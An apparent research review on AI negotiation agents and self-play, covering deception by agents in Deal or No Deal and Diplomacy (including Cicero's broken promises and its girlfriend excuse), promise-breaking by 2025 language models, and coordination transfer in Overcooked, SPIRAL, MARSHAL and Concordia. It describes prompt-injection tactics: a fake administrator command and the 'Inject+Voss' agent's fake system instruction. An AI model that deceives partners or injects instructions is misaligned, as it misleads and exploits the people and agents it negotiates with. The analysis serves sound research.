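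### Feigned interest in worthless items

Lewis and colleagues made an early claim that training to negotiate can teach deception. They found numerous dialogues in which their agent, without being designed to, showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as if making a concession, as it did with the books in the hats dialogue.

Its planning method helps explain how such messages could arise. On each turn, the agent drafted 10 messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The people in the training data were mostly honest, so a model that only imitated them would seldom choose a deceptive message. Planning could still choose one if it deceived the simulated partner, which was trained to imitate people and never learned to distrust messages.

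This simulated partner could be a poor match for real ones. The agent sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that messages with these openings usually came at the end of the human dialogues, when partners had stopped bargaining, so the planner predicted that the other side would accept whatever followed.

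The evidence of deception is weaker than the claim suggests. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the agent feigned interest, or whether it did so more often than the model trained only by imitation. In the hats dialogue, the agent never said it valued the books, and its claim to need the hats was true. Many people open a negotiation the same way, so the agent could have learned this by imitation.

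There is better evidence that the finished agent applied pressure. When talks with people ended in a deal, it averaged 8.0 points and its human partners 7.1, whereas the imitator averaged 6.2 and its human partners 7.6. The pressure worked on people who stayed in the talks, but the finished agent reached a deal about 19 percentage points less often than the imitator.

None of this tests the argument about copies, because Lewis and colleagues froze the agent's training partner to keep the messages close to English. For the same reason, they added one round of imitation training after every four rounds of trial and error. An agent whose language drifts too far from English can't persuade people of anything, so these measures also preserve its ability to mislead them.

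### Broken agreements and sanctions

In Diplomacy, a player can also mislead others by making an agreement and breaking it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents proposed contracts that restricted which orders each side could give, and exchanged no free text. The basic negotiators always kept the contracts they accepted, and they did better than agents that couldn't negotiate.

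The researchers then added agents that broke contracts. One kind chose its orders as if it had never signed. Another chose the orders that would benefit it most if its partner kept the contract. Both gained an advantage over the trusting negotiators.

Sanctions removed most of that advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with a player who had broken a contract. Others also acted to lower that player's expected score, and this combination worked better. Kramár and colleagues then trained an agent to decide when to break contracts with the sanctioning agents. It kept more than 99 per cent of them but still gained a slight advantage. It broke the others mainly late in the game, when the victim had little chance to retaliate.

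These experiments show that an agent can learn to be almost entirely honest if lying is punished. But the researchers built the sanctions in, and a self-play agent would have to learn them. An agent that punishes another often loses points too, so agents that keep learning may stop doing it. DORA, which learned entirely by self-play, seemed not to account for revenge. If copies of an agent don't learn to retaliate against each other, they have less reason to keep their word.

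### Cicero

Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin and colleagues built it with a planning module that chose the orders and a separate language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, that wrote messages to match them.

Cicero's language model learned from internet text and then from human games on webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in all. The researchers labelled each message with an "intent", meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. Because players lie and change their minds, the researchers trained another model to predict these orders from conversations rather than using the orders that followed. They trained it only on cases in which a lie detector judged the player truthful. The language model therefore learned to express a given plan much as an honest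 player would.

During a game, Cicero worked like this:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and its conversations, using a form of piKL. It didn't classify messages as true or false. It considered what people usually do after such a conversation and whether another choice would pay the player better.
2. It chose its own orders as a best response to those predictions, with a small penalty for orders that people would rarely give after the same conversation.
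3. For the player it was writing to, it considered the orders that player was likely to give and picked the ones that helped Cicero most.
4. The language model wrote a message based on both sets of orders.
5. Several filters checked the message before Cicero sent it.
6. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

Self-play trained the networks behind steps 1 and 2, but none of Cicero's language came from it. The copies exchanged no messages during these games, because simulating whole conversations would have taken far too much computation. A piKL penalty kept the copies close to human play.

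One group of filters removed nonsense, catching 83 per cent of it in a small test. Another targeted messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, rejecting 24 per cent of all messages and catching 65 per cent of those experts judged contradictory. Before filtering, experts had rated 93 per cent of the language model's messages as consistent with the plan. If these figures held in real games, about 3 per cent of the messages Cicero sent, or roughly four per game, contradicted its plan.

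A third filter estimated how each message would change the other players' orders and rejected messages that would lower Cicero's expected score. Without it, Cicero might have told a neighbour which province it was about to attack. The filter made Cicero withhold the truth when sharing it would hurt its score, but didn't make it say anything false.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The researchers didn't tell players which games included the agent. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but no message during play showed that anyone had noticed.

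#### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) reject this in *AI deception*, a survey that defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. In one game they cite, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. After Cicero's servers went down, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

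Cicero's defenders can explain many of its broken promises by its constant replanning. Cicero may promise support, then attack instead because a new message led it to a better plan. On this account, each promise matched its plan at the time. Park and colleagues answer that this can't explain the England case, because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England.

Cicero's design helps show how both sides could be partly right. Its messages reflected its planned orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the intents behind its messages came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year didn't have to match anything Cicero had planned. Some messages that contradicted the current plan also got past the filters.

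Cicero's own promises didn't bind it tightly either. It chose the orders a that maximised

u(a) + λ ln τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected payoff, τ(a) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised support, and people who had promised it would be 100 times more likely to give it than to attack. Attacking then needs to pay only 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, more than keeping the promise. If payoffs are shares of the total score, Cicero breaks its word for an extra 1.4 per cent of the points.

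So Cicero usually described its current plan truthfully, but it made promises that its partners had less reason to trust than they may have realised. Whether that counts as deception depends partly on whether deception requires an intention to mislead, which Park and colleagues' definition does not. Either way, Cicero's behaviour is poor evidence about self-play, because it learned its language from people who often lie in Diplomacy, and its makers tried to train it not to lie.

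Cicero also lacked some abilities that a skilled manipulator needs. It considered how a message would affect orders in the current turn, but not how the message would affect relationships over the rest of the game. In one published test conversation, it persuaded a player to give up a claim to Tunis by pointing out which other centres the player could take. Cicero stood to gain from this, but the player could check the reason it gave on the board.

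#### Tactics or persuasion

Cicero may have won mainly because it moved its units well. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) examined this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using about two dozen games between people and Cicero. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but struggled to deceive and persuade them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* summarises their result as showing that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy.

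The results of Diplodocus fit this reading. Playing against people without messages, it scored about as well as Cicero did with messages. The two agents faced different players under different conditions, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. But an agent can clearly score that well without persuading anyone in words, which makes Cicero's win record weak evidence that it had learned to manipulate.

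### Promises by language models without special training

More recent language models can negotiate in Diplomacy with no training for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tested how well four models from 2025 kept their promises when playing France. The researchers analysed eight games per model, using GPT-4o to identify promises and to judge whether the next orders fulfilled them. The share of promises that each model broke was as follows, in per cent:

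| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

The researchers suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit their strategy and broke the most restrictive ones. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but a support order has to name another unit's exact move. In the study's main benchmark, the game software rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. A broken promise may therefore reflect incompetence, a change of plan or a lie, and the counts don't distinguish between them. The judging was also imperfect, as different settings of GPT-4o agreed on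 84 per cent of a sample of messages.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested persuasion by setting up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by a particular method. Mistral-Small, a fairly small model, played all the other powers. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little or no effect. Inserting a fake administrator command into the message worked 31 per cent of the time.

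Apologies also did much better than appeals to reason, so deception was not the only tactic that worked. Success meant only that a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, and the experiment ended too early to show whether the power treated Turkey differently for long. Unlike a copy in self-play, Mistral-Small also had no chance to learn from being fooled.

In ordinary games, OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even as its army grew, but it scored only slightly better than Kimi K2, a difference that could easily have been chance. In games without messages, o3's lead was larger and statistically significant. The researchers suggest that friendly relations may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

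### Why warmth won one contest and ruthlessness another

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people signed up to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, and was explicitly allowed to walk away. GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side.

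Warmth helped mainly by preventing talks from breaking down. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more.

The final study appeared in PNAS in 2026 and covers more than 180,000 negotiations. According to its press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. An agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself.

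But two other successful agents were designed to manipulate or deceive. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned from listening to extract as much value as possible. Inject+Voss sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and falsely assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. This worked very well, particularly for claiming value.

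Inject+Voss succeeded partly because GPT-4o-mini never learned from the competition, although people refined their agents' instructions in practice negotiations. If the model had been trained on its own results, that training would have strongly favored ignoring injected instructions, and the trick might have stopped working, as Italy's promises did.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) seems at first to contradict the competition's results. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked 10 books themselves, which let Anthropic measure how well each agent had served its owner.

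According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, 201 employees took part in markets that Anthropic ran with AI agents. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Claude Haiku to the stronger Claude Opus made about six times as much difference. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more.

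The competition measured warmth, which is largely a matter of manner, while Project Swap varied whose interests the agent was meant to serve. An agent can pursue only its owner's interests and still be friendly, as Therapist 2.0 did. An agent that also tries to help everyone else will sometimes give up a book its owner would have liked, so it is unsurprising that the selfish agents had a small advantage.

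A failed negotiation probably had different consequences in the two studies, too. The competition gave an agent only one partner in each negotiation, whereas an agent on an open trading floor could look for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm agent reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and earns 5 points per deal, while a ruthless one reaches a deal 60 per cent of the time and earns 6. In a single negotiation, the warm agent averages 4.5 points and the ruthless one 3.6. If both can try a second partner after a failure, with the same odds, the ruthless agent moves ahead, averaging 5.04 points to the warm agent's 4.95. The chance to find another partner might explain part of the difference, although neither study tested this.

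### Which systems learned by self-play

The systems in this debate learned in very different ways:

| System | How it learned to negotiate | Where its language came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Liao and colleagues) | Self-play with messages | Pretraining, then self-play |
| Richelieu (Guan and colleagues) | Self-play with messages, which added to a memory | Pretraining |
| Cicero (Bakhtin and colleagues) | Self-play without messages, tied to human play, then planning | Internet text and human games |
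| Deal or No Deal agent (Lewis and colleagues) | Training against a frozen imitator, plus planning | Human dialogues |
| Contract breaker (Kramár and colleagues) | Training against fixed sanctioning agents | No free text |
| Diplomacy models (*Democratizing Diplomacy*) | Instructions only | Pretraining |
| Competition agents (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Instructions only | Pretraining |
| Project Swap agents (Anthropic) | Instructions and a short interview | Pretraining |

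Only GPT-3.5 and Richelieu exchanged messages with copies of themselves during self-play. Liao and colleagues counted inconsistent messages but not successful lies, and Guan and colleagues tested whether self-play helped Richelieu win. The best-known examples of deception come from systems that learned their language from people, and from systems whose partners could not learn to stop believing them.

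## Does learned coordination carry over to new partners and new games?

Copies of an agent often coordinate very well with each other after self-play. To find out whether the agent has learned anything more general, researchers test whether it still coordinates well with a different agent, with people, in a new layout of the game or in a new game. Papers tend to call success at any of these tests "generalisation", although the tests measure quite different things.

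### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with a counter in the middle, and self-play has taught both copies to walk round it clockwise.

A new partner from a separate training run may walk anticlockwise, and then the two cooks block each other. If they don't block each other, the agent may have learned to watch its partner and adjust, or both runs may have settled on clockwise by chance. A good score with new partners is therefore weaker evidence of this skill than it looks.

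In a new layout, with the pots and plates in different places, an agent that memorised a sequence of steps will fail even when paired with a copy of itself. If the copies succeed, they have learned something about cooking that applies beyond one kitchen. But they still share all their habits, so their success is weak evidence of how well either would do with an unfamiliar partner.

Unlike a new partner, a new game changes the rules and rewards. Improvement at a game the agent never trained on is the most impressive result, but also the hardest to interpret. The agent may coordinate better, or it may just reason more carefully or make fewer illegal moves. To tell these apart, researchers also need to test the agent on problems it solves alone.

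People bring conventions from outside the game, make mistakes that no trained agent makes, and adapt as they play. An agent can therefore score well with people because the people adapted to it.

### One partner, many kitchens

Most attempts to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners vary the training partners and keep the game fixed. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) instead trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in a new layout each time.

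Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, maximises

E_m[S(π, π, m)]

where S(π, π, m) is the score when two copies with strategy π work together in layout m, and the average runs over layouts.

Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why this should help with strangers. Two players, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid. They earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares, and each player loses 1 point every step. If the green squares are always at the top and bottom, self-play may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down". As in the invented support game, another run may settle on the opposite, so a red player from the first run and a blue player from the second both go to the top.

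When the squares and starting positions change every time, a convention like "red goes up" stops working, but players can still succeed with a rule that refers to the task, such as heading for a free green square and switching if the other player gets there first. This kind of rule also works with many unfamiliar partners.

The agent scored 0.931 with partners from separate runs in the original version of this game, which the researchers had kept out of its training. A player that responded perfectly to its partner would reach a square in three steps, earn 2 points for each of the remaining 97 steps, and finish with 191 out of 200, or 0.955. Ordinary self-play did much worse. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with a population of partners, beat ordinary self-play in the original layout but failed when the researchers moved the squares.

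#### Overcooked

Jha and colleagues then built a generator for Overcooked kitchens. It takes the walls from one of five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and serving points at random where the cooks can reach them, sometimes adds extra ones, and rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens. They kept the five standard kitchens out of the agent's training and used them to test it.

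The researchers compared the agent with three methods that trained agents in a single kitchen: ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, and E3T, the strongest existing method for working with new partners in one kitchen. E3T mixes random moves into the partner's play during self-play and trains an extra network to predict the partner's actions. Training lasted 3 billion steps for every method, and they ran each method six times so that they could pair agents from separate runs.

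In the five standard kitchens, the agent trained across many kitchens had the highest average score with new partners, although only its rivals had trained in those five. In 100 other kitchens that no agent had seen, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of moves, such as going to the third square from the left, rather than how to cook and serve onions.

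The zeros are unsurprising for agents trained in only one kitchen. The result in the standard kitchens matters more, because it shows that varying the layout can prepare an agent for new partners. But the comparison doesn't include an agent trained with many partners *and* in many kitchens, which might do better than both.

All six runs might have learned the same habit by chance, such as walking clockwise. To check for this, the researchers paired agents trained by different methods. They treated the scores as payoffs in a larger game in which each player chooses a training method. They then simulated a population that shifts towards the methods that score best. In both sets of kitchens, the population shifted towards agents trained across many kitchens or a fine-tuned version of them. This makes a coincidence of this kind less likely, although all the partners had similar training.

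In a 2024 study by Ruhdorfer and colleagues, however, agents trained on generated kitchens did poorly with new partners in new kitchens. Jha and colleagues, who cite the study, point out that its generator could produce kitchens in which cooperation was impossible.

#### Fine-tuning on one kitchen

Jha and colleagues also made five copies of a trained agent and gave each another 100 million steps of self-play, about 3 per cent of the original training, in one of the standard kitchens. The copies became better at working with new partners in those kitchens, significantly outscoring agents trained by ordinary self-play and by Fictitious Co-Play, but they became worse in the 100 generated kitchens.

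Self-play in a single kitchen can improve cooperation with new partners if the agent starts with good general habits and the extra training is brief. In Diplomacy, agents that started from human play did worse with others the longer they trained by self-play. The kitchen experiment doesn't show whether its agent would also get worse after a few billion more steps.

#### Playing with people

For the human test, 80 people recruited online played in the two hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. They played rounds with different agents in random order and rated each one. The agent trained across many kitchens scored significantly higher with these players than Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested.

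Although the agent scored less than E3T, people preferred it. They rated it the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them least often. The fine-tuned version's overall ratings were significantly higher than E3T's. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent scored less partly because it adapted to people even when their plans were poor. It may also have learned less about the kitchen. Agents trained in one kitchen failed when they had to work with people in another, and people rated them the most frustrating partners.

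This is good evidence that self-play can teach coordination that carries over to new partners, new layouts and people at the same time. However, both cooks receive the same reward, so they have nothing to negotiate. An agent loses little by moving out of its partner's way when they share the reward for the soup. In a negotiation, the same habit could lead it to give up part of its share whenever the other side refuses to compromise, as happened when Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents met stubborn ones.

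### Language models trained on several games

A language model can play many games without any change to its design, so it suits tests of transfer between games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models by self-play on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, and the two place different values on these goods.

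One model plays both sides. The two sides may have unequal chances, since the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so the training method keeps a running average b of the rewards for each side of each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

where R is the latest reward and α sets how slowly the average changes. The model then learns from R − b, so a win from a strong position counts for less than a win from a weak one. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps, and their accuracy on maths problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

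The researchers tested versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the test games were new to the models, including Pig Dice, a game of pushing one's luck, and Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other about which statement is true. The win rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation | Pig Dice (new) | Truth and Deception (new) |
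|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 56.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 97.6 | 79.9 |
| Trained on poker | 31.0 | 48.5 | 28.7 | 98.8 | 81.6 |
| Trained on negotiation | 27.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 | 98.6 | 82.8 |
| Trained on all three | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, no self-play | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |

Training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no bargaining, almost doubled the model's win rate in Simple Negotiation. This gain was nearly two-thirds of the gain from training on negotiation itself. The most likely reason is that the model could hardly play before training. In tic-tac-toe and poker, it won less often than a program choosing moves at random, and its games early in training lasted only 1.7 moves on average. Training on any of the three games could teach it to produce legal moves and think before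 making them.

The instruction-tuned model's results support this reading, since it beat every self-play model at Simple Negotiation without any self-play training. Training on negotiation still had some benefit. When the three specialists played one another, the one trained on negotiation won 62.7 per cent of its negotiation games and did slightly better than the other two at Truth and Deception.

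#### Better reasoning

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve reasoning, which they measured on eight sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions that the model answers alone. Training on all three games raised the average score from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, while training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7 per cent.

A maths exam requires no coordination, so much of what the agent learned must have been general reasoning. The gain was also much smaller for models that already reasoned or followed instructions well. It was 1.4 points for a version of Qwen trained on a stronger model's reasoning and 2.0 points for an instruction-tuned Llama model.

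Self-play seems to have been important for this gain. In one comparison, the model trained at poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, instead of itself. It went from winning none of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning score ended at 33.4 per cent, slightly below where it started. Self-play on the same game, where the opponent improved along with the model, raised the score to 43.4 per cent.

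#### Adding a cooperative game

SPIRAL's training games are all zero-sum. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on two zero-sum games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and a cooperative one, a miniature version of the card game Hanabi. They then tested it on a harder game of each type: Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger version of Hanabi. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 per cent at Leduc poker and 22.9 per cent at the larger Hanabi.

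The Hanabi result is limited evidence about coordination. The model always played with a copy of itself, so the result shows transfer to a larger version of the game but doesn't test new partners. Training on tic-tac-toe alone also produced most of the improvement, with a score of 29.8 at the larger Hanabi, compared with 33.9 for a model trained on miniature Hanabi.

Yuan and colleagues went further than SPIRAL by testing their models in teams. In one system, copies of a model debate the answer to a question. In the other, they work on it together. The table shows the average across seven sets of maths and knowledge questions, in per cent:

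| Model | Alone | In a debate | In a cooperative team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no self-play | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| MARSHAL, poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, Hanabi only | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The MARSHAL model trained on all three games improved by 2.1 points when working alone, 3.5 in a debate and 3.0 in a team. SPIRAL's gain was larger alone than in either group. This difference is some evidence that MARSHAL also taught the model to work with others, since one might expect gains from general reasoning alone to follow SPIRAL's pattern. In the debate, failures in which models ignored one another or wandered off the task fell by more than failures of formatting and instruction-following.

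The differences are small, however. The largest gain Yuan and colleagues report in the cooperative team is 10 points on AIME, or three more correct answers on a 30-question maths exam. The model trained only on poker, a competitive game, did exactly as well in that team as the one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game. This doesn't fit their suggestion that cooperative games prepare a model for cooperative teams and competitive games prepare it for debates. In both systems, the models also shared the aim of reaching the right answer, even when one had to argue against the other.

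Training against a fixed opponent again produced narrower results. A model trained to play tic-tac-toe against an expert program became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play version but worse at Connect Four and much worse at Hanabi. A model trained on poker in this way scored zero in every other game. Those zeros look more like a general breakdown than the result of a strategy that suits only poker, so the poker comparison may exaggerate the advantage of self-play.

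### Unfamiliar company in mixed-motive games

Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing learning agents, was an early attempt to test whether an agent can find common ground with strangers who want something different, which none of the tests described so far does. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) described the first version, which had about 85 scenarios. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) revised and expanded it in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Each scenario places the tested agents in a world with players they have not met, and in most scenarios the players' interests partly conflict.

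One of these worlds is Clean Up, which *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also uses. Seven players earn a point for each apple they pick in an orchard. Apples keep growing only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the river, and each player would prefer that someone else do it. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps. An agent that has learned to take turns cleaning with copies of itself may be placed with new partners that never clean.

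A later contest used Melting Pot to compare submitted agents. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the contest scored agents relative to a set of baseline agents, with 0 for the worst baseline and 1 for the best. If the worst baseline earned 20 apples per player and the best earned 100, an agent that earned 60 would score 0.5. A score above 1 means that an agent beat every baseline, but the baselines may have cooperated badly.

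#### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held with the NeurIPS conference in 2024, ran this kind of test in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the surrounding code for memory, planning and instructions. The contest therefore measured how well agents designed by people generalise, not what self-play teaches.

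There were five kinds of situation:

- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Friends with different favourites choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning.
- Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Teams could practise on public versions for two months. The organisers then tested the agents on held-back versions with different places, times and numbers of players. In some tests most of the players were copies of the agent, while in others the agent joined a group that had its own way of doing things, much like the lone agent in the one-versus-six test. The organisers designed most situations so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides.

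The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five submitted agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Situations that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging bad behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the public versions, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs to situations they knew.

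The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another. MegaMind, which had come first in the earlier tests among the organisers' characters, now had the lowest Elo rating, below the baseline. It ranked fourth of six under three other scoring methods. Its earlier lead over the fourth-placed agent had been only 24 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of the time, but it did not keep even that narrow lead among other strong entries.

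The agents' designs may help explain the results. MegaMind had a set of expert "personalities" and chose the one best suited to countering its opponents. The winner of the final round looked for common ground between the other players while tracking its own expected profit. The runner-up modeled the situation and the other players before asking for advice based on game theory. The third-placed agent rated every action for possible losses and chose the safest. There was only one example of each design, so we can't tell from the contest which feature made the difference, but Smith and colleagues find that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the baseline.

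Two teams designed their agents to benefit from meeting copies of themselves. Sherlock looked for likely allies and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any, while Secret AIgent tried to detect its clones so that they could cooperate. They came 23rd and 20th of 26, both below the baseline. Recognising copies doesn't help an agent when it is the only one of its kind, though these agents may have had other weaknesses.

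Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and teams complained that their agents' actions often didn't match their statements. A current model would probably avoid many of these failures. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar situations is more likely to persist, because it came partly from how people designed and tuned the agents.

### From one negotiation game to another

None of these studies trained an agent by self-play on one negotiation game and then tested it with new partners on a different one. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the claim that learned coordination carries over between negotiation games.

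SPIRAL comes closest to testing whether learned coordination carries over to a new game. Liu and colleagues tested their models on a version of Simple Negotiation with eight resources instead of five. The model trained by self-play on all three games won 31.0 per cent of its games against Gemini in this version, compared with 33.2 per cent in the original. The win rate of the model trained by imitation fell from 26.7 to 8.7 per cent. The self-play model's skill therefore carried over to the new layout. But every game in SPIRAL ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. A trade that leaves both players richer can't raise both rewards, so the models were learning to come out ahead in trading, not to reach deals that suit both sides.

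The haggling buyer described earlier kept much of its advantage with new products and new sellers. However, it had trained against a fixed seller, and every test used the same game.

One could try to repeat the success in Overcooked by having copies of an agent bargain across many different games. This should remove conventions that depend on a particular game, such as "the first player always takes the hats", which stops working once there are no hats. But it would not remove conventions that work in every game, even if they are as arbitrary as driving on the left.

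Deal or No Deal provides an example of learned coordination that carries over between games, since its items and values change each time. In the zero-sum version, Liao and colleagues' model still learned to enter its partner's items instead of its own, and copies of the model can follow that rule with any pool of items.

Norms of fairness are harder to remove by training on more games, because the same norm can apply across many games. Suppose one training run produces agents that choose the deal with the highest total payoff, and another produces agents that choose the most equal deal. Copies of the same agent would still agree with each other in every game, so neither norm would prevent a deal between them. Training on more games of the same kind would make each agent more consistent but would not bring the two norms closer together.

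Language models might avoid some of this trouble because they start with similar ideas of fairness, learned from human writing. When Liao and colleagues tested the model with people, it faced new partners but played the game it had trained on.
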